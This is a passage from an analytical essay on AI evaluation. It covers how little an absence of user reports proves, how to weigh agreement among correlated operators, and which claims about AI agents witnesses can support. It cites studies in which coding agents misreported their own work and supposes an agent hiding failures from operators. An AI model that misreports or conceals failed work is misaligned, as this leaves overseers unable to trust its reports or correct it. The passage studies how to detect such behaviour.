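If only 5% of cases would lead to a report, the absence of reports is much less reassuring. For a true rate *p*, the expected number of reports is 3,000 × 0.05 × *p*, which reaches 3 when *p* is 2%. The upper bound is therefore about 2%, 20 times what it would be if every case were reported. The bound rises to 10% if 1% of cases would lead to a report, and if only one case in 1,000 would, the absence of reports doesn't rule out any rate.

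A reporting rate of 5% is plausible, since doctors often report the side effects of drugs at a similar rate. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, which found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Reporting is harder for an operator, who first has to discover that the agent has hidden something, than for a doctor, who can see the patient's skin.

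Programmers let many false claims pass even when they could object by typing a sentence. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 moments in 20,574 coding sessions when a programmer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Of these, 22.58% concerned an agent misreporting its own work, or about 18 for every 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues checked only one report per session against the log and found a false or unsupported claim in 37 of every 100 reports. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different samples and some of the claims may have been too minor to mention, but it suggests that programmers objected to fewer than half of the false claims. Formal reports to the developer may miss even more, because they take more effort than a reply to the agent.

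A lack of reports is better evidence that something hasn't happened when people would notice it and want to talk about it. In a summary of its review, METR (2026) said that, based only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field, which researchers would have had good reason to announce. A lack of reported failures is weaker evidence when operators may not know about the failures.

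Now suppose the company asks five operators, chosen in advance, and all five say the agent has hidden a failure from them. Before asking, the company thought there was a 2% chance that the agent had a real tendency to do this. Each report is four times as likely if the agent has the tendency as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, together they multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. The odds go from 49 to 1 against to about 21 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 95%.

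But the operators may have used the same faulty monitoring program or read the same article. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the formula for the effective number of witnesses gives about 1.47 instead of 5. The odds then rise by a factor of 4^1.47, or about 7.7, and the probability rises to only about 14%.

This adjustment is a rule of thumb. The formula is exact for the average of several numerical estimates, but one correlation does not fully determine how much five matching reports should change the odds. Suppose each operator would report the problem 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Suppose also that all five rely on a single observation 60% of the time and judge independently the rest of the time. The correlation is again 0.6, but the five reports multiply the odds by only about 5.1, raising the probability to about 9%.

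How the company found the five operators matters just as much. If one operator in 500 wrongly suspects the agent of hiding a failure, 3,000 deployments will produce about six false reports. Five complaints from operators who came forward unprompted would then be no evidence of a problem.

The starting probability of 2% is also very low, given how often agents misreported their work in the studies by Yang, Smyth and their colleagues. If it were 50%, the same correlated reports would raise the probability to about 88%. But even 14% is enough to justify comparing a sample of the agent's reports with its logs, which would provide much better evidence than a sixth operator's opinion.

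### Which claims witnesses can help with

The value of agreement among witnesses depends on whether they could have seen what they describe. The table assumes that they observed it separately and that someone has checked how they know about it.

| Type of claim | Example | What corroboration can do | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible ability | The agent can repair this kind of fault | Support the claim | A saved session that someone else can reproduce |
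| Common, visible behaviour | The agent often ignores instructions | Support the claim | A random sample of sessions, to find out how often |
| A recent change | The model became worse last week | Raise an alarm | The old and new versions tried on the same tasks |
| An inability | The model cannot replace a researcher | Raise an alarm, if several people report successes | Harder tests, and users skilled at getting the best from the model |
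| An effect on a whole organisation | AI has doubled the pace of research | Raise an alarm | Measures of progress from before and after |
| The absence of hidden misconduct | The agent does not hide failed work | Raise an alarm, if people report cases | Logs that the agent cannot alter |
| Safety in conditions nobody has met | The model will not cause a catastrophe | No help | Limits on what the model can do, or a delay |
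| The behaviour of a model nobody has used | The next version will be honest | No help | Tests of that version before release |
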